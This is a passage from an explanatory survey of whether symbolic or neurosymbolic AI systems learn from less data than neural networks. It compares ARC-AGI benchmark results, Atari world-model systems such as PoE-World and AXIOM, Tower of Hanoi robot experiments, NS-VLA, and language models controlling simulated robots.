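|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
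| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

The scores on the first two benchmarks mainly measure reasoning about symbols, because language models normally receive the grids as text, so they don't show that the same models could solve the puzzles from photographs. They are still evidence that general-purpose training can produce a solver for unfamiliar rules without hand-written operations for objects, cavities or symmetry.

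Smaller models have also caught up quickly. The ARC Prize contest requires entries to run on limited hardware without internet access, and tests them on hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which combines program search with a language model. It uses a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another stage examines the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. AlexNot also searches for programs, but here the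 language model can write any program, and its pretraining makes it more likely to write plausible ones.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games in which a player has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both models scored below 1% in the spring. They often identified correctly what a single action did but were wrong about how the game worked. GPT-6 reached almost 100% in September.

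The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only its written notes between moves. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from another set-up, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. In the standard set-up, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation that the model made up for its notes as it played. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which the model named by their colour numbers. These notes work like a scene table and a domain-specific language for one game, and nobody supplied either. A person can read this notation as plain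 text, unlike the position indices that researchers found in the activations of vision-language models.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. That is very data-efficient if we count only actions in the game, but Astra had already had a frontier model's pretraining.

When Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and programs to track patrolling guards. Other developers build this step into their systems. Tycho, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, lets a multimodal model request a program that implements the game's rules. The system tests this program against what happens in the game and uses it for planning. Tycho solved all of the public demonstration games in July 2026 for $2,986, some weeks before GPT-6 came out. Its developers could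 study those games in advance, so the result isn't comparable with scores on hidden games. But advocates of symbols can fairly point out that both Tycho and the strongest general model did well by writing explicit rules and checking them.

### What each solver brought to the puzzles

All of these solvers see the same few examples of a new rule. They differ greatly in what else they use:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost or computation | Used beyond the puzzle's own examples |
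|---|---:|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle | Hand-written operations and pattern matchers |
| Das and colleagues | 24.4% | Repeated calls to three large models | 22 hand-written operations, pretraining |
| NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle | Synthetic puzzles, pretraining |
| Hu and colleagues, one network | 8.3% | About 70 seconds on a graphics card per puzzle | 400 puzzles with about 400,000 generated pairs |
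| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 per puzzle | Large-scale pretraining |
| Frieder | 87.2% | Four graphics cards for 12 hours | Pretraining, further training on puzzle-solving runs |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | Large-scale pretraining |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The models with the most pretraining clearly score highest, but nobody outside the companies that built them knows how many similar puzzles were in their training data. Das and colleagues couldn't rule out that the training data for the models they used included the public puzzles themselves.

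Comparing AlexNot with the network of Hu and colleagues is more useful for the question of data, because neither had any language pretraining. AlexNot trained on no examples and scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the network, which had trained on hundreds of thousands. This supports the claim that symbols reduce the need for examples, at least when someone has written suitable operations. But people also wrote the programs that produced the network's examples, so both systems relied on human knowledge of the puzzles.

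Networks trained from scratch have also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026, higher than AlexNot and NVARC combined. For this dispute, its score would matter less than whether it learned from less data or from many more synthetic puzzles.

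## Games and robots

Programs that play games or control robots learn from experience, which researchers measure in steps of play, minutes or demonstrations. By these measures, some systems built around symbols or objects need far less data than competing systems, in one case over 250 times less.

The usual pixel-level approach is reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, such as points in a game. Many systems also learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, so they can plan ahead or train on simulated experience. A world model can be a neural network or a set of rules about objects.

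### A world model made of small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, learned rules for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the second, the player has to avoid skulls and climb ladders to reach a key. Learning works like this:

1. A demonstration of less than a minute (under 1,000 frames) shows how the game behaves. It doesn't have to show good play, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge never scores a point.
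2. A language model receives a few moments of play at a time, each with the objects before and after an action, and writes short Python rules that might explain the changes.
3. An optimizer gives each rule a weight according to how well it helps predict the recorded play, and the system deletes rules with very low weights.
4. A planner uses the remaining rules to choose actions, and the new experience goes back into steps 2 and 3.

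Two such rules, the second of them made up for illustration, might look like this:

```
if action == LEFT and on_platform(player):   player.velocity_x = -2
if touching(player, wall):                   player.velocity_x = 0
```

The system turns each rule into probabilities, with most of the probability on the rule's own value and a little on every other value. A rule that doesn't apply makes all values equally likely. To get a prediction for a velocity v, the system multiplies the rules' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight θ:

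```
P(v) ∝ Π_i P_i(v)^θ_i
```

Suppose there are five possible velocities, from −2 to 2, and each rule gives a probability of 0.8 to the velocity it predicts and 0.05 to each of the others. When the player pushes left against a wall, one rule predicts −2 and the wall rule predicts 0. If both rules have a weight of 1, velocities of −2 and 0 each get a probability of 46%. If the recorded play shows the player stopping at walls, training raises the weight of the wall rule. At a weight of 2, the probability of stopping is 93%.

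WorldCoder, an earlier system, has a language model write the whole world model as a single program. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World's program had over 4,000 lines and kept the player on platforms and ladders.

The table compares both with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's, and 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge means the player got the key. The altered versions use the same kinds of object in new arrangements, such as three balls and three opponents in Pong. No new demonstration was provided for them.

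| Agent | Steps of play | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random play | – | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | demonstration and up to 3,000 | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | demonstration and up to 3,000 | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

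PoE-World used fewer than 4,000 steps to learn Pong, including the demonstration, while PPO needed over a million to overtake it. But PoE-World still lost at Pong by a wide margin. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World got the key, which PPO never did, although PoE-World's planning succeeded in only five of nine attempts.

Instead of pixels, PoE-World received a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities from a program called OCAtari. OCAtari often missed objects, so the team had to repair its output by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. PPO usually learns Atari games from the screen image, and if it did so here, it had to use part of its million steps to learn to recognize a ball. PoE-World also had a demonstration and a language model whose training data probably included text about both games, while PPO had neither.

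Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from the object lists, but they can't explain all of it, because WorldCoder had the same lists, demonstrations and kind of language model and made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also trained PPO inside PoE-World's Pong rules before it played the real game. PPO then needed 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, instead of a million.

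### Objects from pixels in 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that does not need an object list. It starts from raw pixels and contains no neural network. It treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position, and groups the points into coloured blobs, one per object. It then sorts the blobs into types by colour and shape, so whatever it learns about one ball applies to every ball.

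AXIOM describes motion with a shared library of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding. Each pattern l is a linear rule for an object's next state x:

```
x_next = D_l x + b_l
```

If D_l leaves the state unchanged and b_l subtracts 2 from the horizontal position, the object moves two units left on every step. AXIOM represents a collision as a switch from one such pattern to another. Another part of the system learns when an object switches, based on the player's action and the nearest object's type and distance.

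The library starts almost empty. When a new observation doesn't fit any existing pattern well enough, AXIOM adds a new pattern. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging similar patterns and keeps the merges that don't make its predictions worse. For instance, it may have recorded several events in which a ball hit the bottom of the screen and the player lost points. Merging them gives the general rule that a ball hitting the bottom anywhere is bad. Without merging, AXIOM's total reward fell from 190 to 45 in a game called Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

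To choose an action, AXIOM imagines many possible futures and prefers those that promise reward or would teach it something about the game.

Heins and colleagues compared it with two pixel-based learners. DreamerV3 learns a neural world model and practises inside it, while BBF learns which actions pay off without a world model. All three played ten new games for 10,000 steps each, and the table shows the total reward they collected:

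| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

In the figures Heins and colleagues report, AXIOM was clearly ahead of both rivals in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt but behind both in Cross and Drive. They nevertheless write that it did at least as well as both in every game. The rivals improved with more play, even in games where they were no better than random after 10,000 steps.

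All three learners received pixels, so AXIOM's lead did not come from being given a list of objects. Its built-in assumptions probably explain a lot of the lead. The games consist of single-colour shapes that move smoothly and interact when they come close, which matches those assumptions almost exactly. The same team designed both AXIOM and the games. AXIOM also received full-size frames, while the other two received shrunken ones, as in their published versions.

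One experiment shows how hand-written knowledge can replace experience. When the team specified how close two objects must be to interact, AXIOM's reward in Explode rose from 180 to 234, but they had to tune that distance separately for each game. They acknowledge that people engineered AXIOM's assumptions, and they leave Atari and Minecraft to future work.

Pixel-based learners already play much more complicated games. Dreamer 4, a 2025 successor to DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game itself. But learned video models can make strange mistakes. According to Piriyakulkij and colleagues, Diamond, a network that predicts the next image of a game, still let players walk through walls after training on almost 100 hours of footage. A rule that players can't pass through walls would prevent this, provided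 the system can find the walls.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Many robot researchers now use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares π0, an open VLA from Physical Intelligence, with a hybrid system at Tufts University. Both had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a simulated robot arm, moving a stack of blocks from one platform to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

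π0 trained on 300 recordings, half of them complete solutions of the three-block puzzle. The hybrid trained on 50 recordings of single moves and never saw a solution. A three-block solution takes seven moves, so π0 saw at least 1,050 moves, over 20 times as many as the hybrid. The team also trained a second version of π0 to follow one instruction at a time, such as "Pick the blue block", and gave it a correct plan.

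| | π0, whole task | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Success at a single move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

It would be easy to conclude that π0 couldn't work out the puzzle and the hybrid could. But most of the gap on three blocks seems to come from how reliably each system picks up and puts down a block. If every move succeeds independently, the chance of completing seven in a row is:

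```
π0, whole task:            0.87^7  = 38%     (measured: 34%)
π0 with a correct plan:    0.596^7 =  3%     (measured:  0%)
Hybrid:                    0.99^7  = 93%     (measured: 95%)
```

The moves weren't independent, since π0's failures clustered early in the puzzle, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of these failures to poor movements, such as missed grasps. The hybrid probably grips better partly because it represents objects, even if planning doesn't help. Its controllers receive the relevant block's position relative to the gripper, while π0 has to extract this from the images.

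The standard training software converted π0's movement data in a way meant for a different format, which may have put π0 at a disadvantage. The team reports that turning this conversion off didn't change the overall pattern.

The four-block puzzle is better evidence for symbols. It takes 15 moves, so at 87% reliability per move, π0 would solve it in about 12% of attempts, but none succeeded. Both versions tended to repeat the opening of the three-block solution, even when instructed to put the first block somewhere else, while the hybrid's planner computed a new plan.

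People labelled how the arrangements in the hybrid's recordings followed from one another, and a solver derived the rules for moving blocks from those labels. The hybrid also had an existing planning program and a detector trained to find the blocks, and a user described the start and the goal in symbols. π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to infer the rules from its recordings. Because π0 was pretrained on more data, the hybrid used less data by most counts, but it used more human labelling.

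Matthias Scheutz, who led the work, said in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules "limit the amount of trial and error during learning". That explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because both systems learned by copying demonstrations. The hybrid's advantage came from dividing the task into short, reusable skills and using a planner to order them.

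The energy savings may also be smaller in other settings. The hybrid used about 90% less energy than π0 per attempt at the three-block puzzle. *SkipVLA* (2026) combined classical planning with two newer VLAs on a real robot, with the VLAs still doing part of the work. This reduced the energy per attempt by 29% for one VLA and 52% for the other.

### Five demonstrations per task

Unlike the Tufts hybrid, the system in *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a VLA and adds a symbolic plan. A hand-written grammar splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into pick, place and close, three of the seven actions it uses. The VLA receives the full instruction plus the current step. The system moves to the next step only when a small network classifies the current one as complete and a simple rule confirms it. For example, the rule doesn't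 count a pick as finished unless the gripper is holding something.

This lets tasks share training data. A robot trained on a recording of a bowl being put in a drawer also learns to pick up the bowl in any other task, which is the reuse of parts that advocates of symbols promise.

NS-VLA trained on five demonstrations for each of 40 tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. It succeeded 76.5% of the time. VLA-Adapter, the network it was built on, succeeded 71.2% of the time after training on the same demonstrations. On the ten long tasks, NS-VLA scored 42.0% and VLA-Adapter 29.3%. With a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts at simple picking and placing, and VLA-Adapter in 40.

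Besides the five demonstrations, NS-VLA practised each task 64 times in simulation and learned from its successes. Without this practice, its score on a larger test of the long tasks fell from 40.6% to 28.2%, about the same as VLA-Adapter's. Zhu and colleagues argue that the plan made practice useful, because NS-VLA succeeded in 195 of 640 practice attempts at the long tasks and VLA-Adapter in none.

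That zero is suspicious because VLA-Adapter averaged 29.5% on these tasks over three training runs, which would give nearly 190 successes in 640 attempts. But its results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 25.6 points), so its practice probably started from a run that had gone badly. NS-VLA averaged 45.3% with much less variation. The plan may have made training more dependable, but three runs are too few to be sure.

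End-to-end models can do far better on LIBERO with more practice. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the score of OpenVLA-OFT, a larger VLA, from 48.9% after one demonstration per task to 99.0%. OpenVLA-OFT's base model had pretrained on nearly a million robot recordings, whereas NS-VLA's network had no robot pretraining. Someone with a slow, fragile robot and few recordings might still prefer NS-VLA's approach, since practising thousands of times is much easier in simulation than on a real robot.

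### Language models at the controls

General-purpose models have recently become competitive with systems designed for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise each task five times and keep only its own notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

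According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best system completes 43% of the tasks in at least four out of five attempts, up from 25% three months earlier. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

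Language models do better at deciding what to do than at handling objects. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which four leading models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a dedicated robot model, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

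These results don't settle whether symbols reduce the amount of data needed to learn. The models had only five practice attempts per task, but they had already been through an enormous amount of pretraining. They also depend on other trained systems to move. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, and that they can't control a humanoid without a pretrained controller. The total should also include the experience used to train that controller.

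It's also unclear which side of the dispute these models are evidence for. Nobody built a symbolic layer into them, but Astra carried its practice into the scored episodes as text and code, much like the notes it made for itself in the ARC-AGI-3 games. V-JEPA 2, which learns a robot's movements directly from video, is a purer example of learning without symbols.

Comparing similar models with and without explicit rules is more informative, because pretraining then matters less. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family in two simulated households. In the hybrid system, a vision-language model explores the house and records facts such as "the apple is inside the fridge", which the system accepts only if several views or a successful action support them. A language model then writes a plan, while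 a set of rules blocks every impossible action and a search compares the rest.

The hybrid with a 4-billion-parameter model beat a 27-billion-parameter model that chose actions directly from images, by 32 percentage points on one household benchmark and 63 on the other. On the second benchmark, the rules and the search together solved over 95% of tasks, but either one alone solved less than a third. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found a similar advantage on block puzzles when a vision-language model described the scene and a symbolic search made the plan.

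The hybrid needed no training for these tasks, but it received the rules of each household and goals already written in symbols. Each action was a whole step, such as opening a fridge, so the test didn't involve gripping anything. Most of the hybrid's remaining failures happened when it misread the scene, which the rules couldn't correct.
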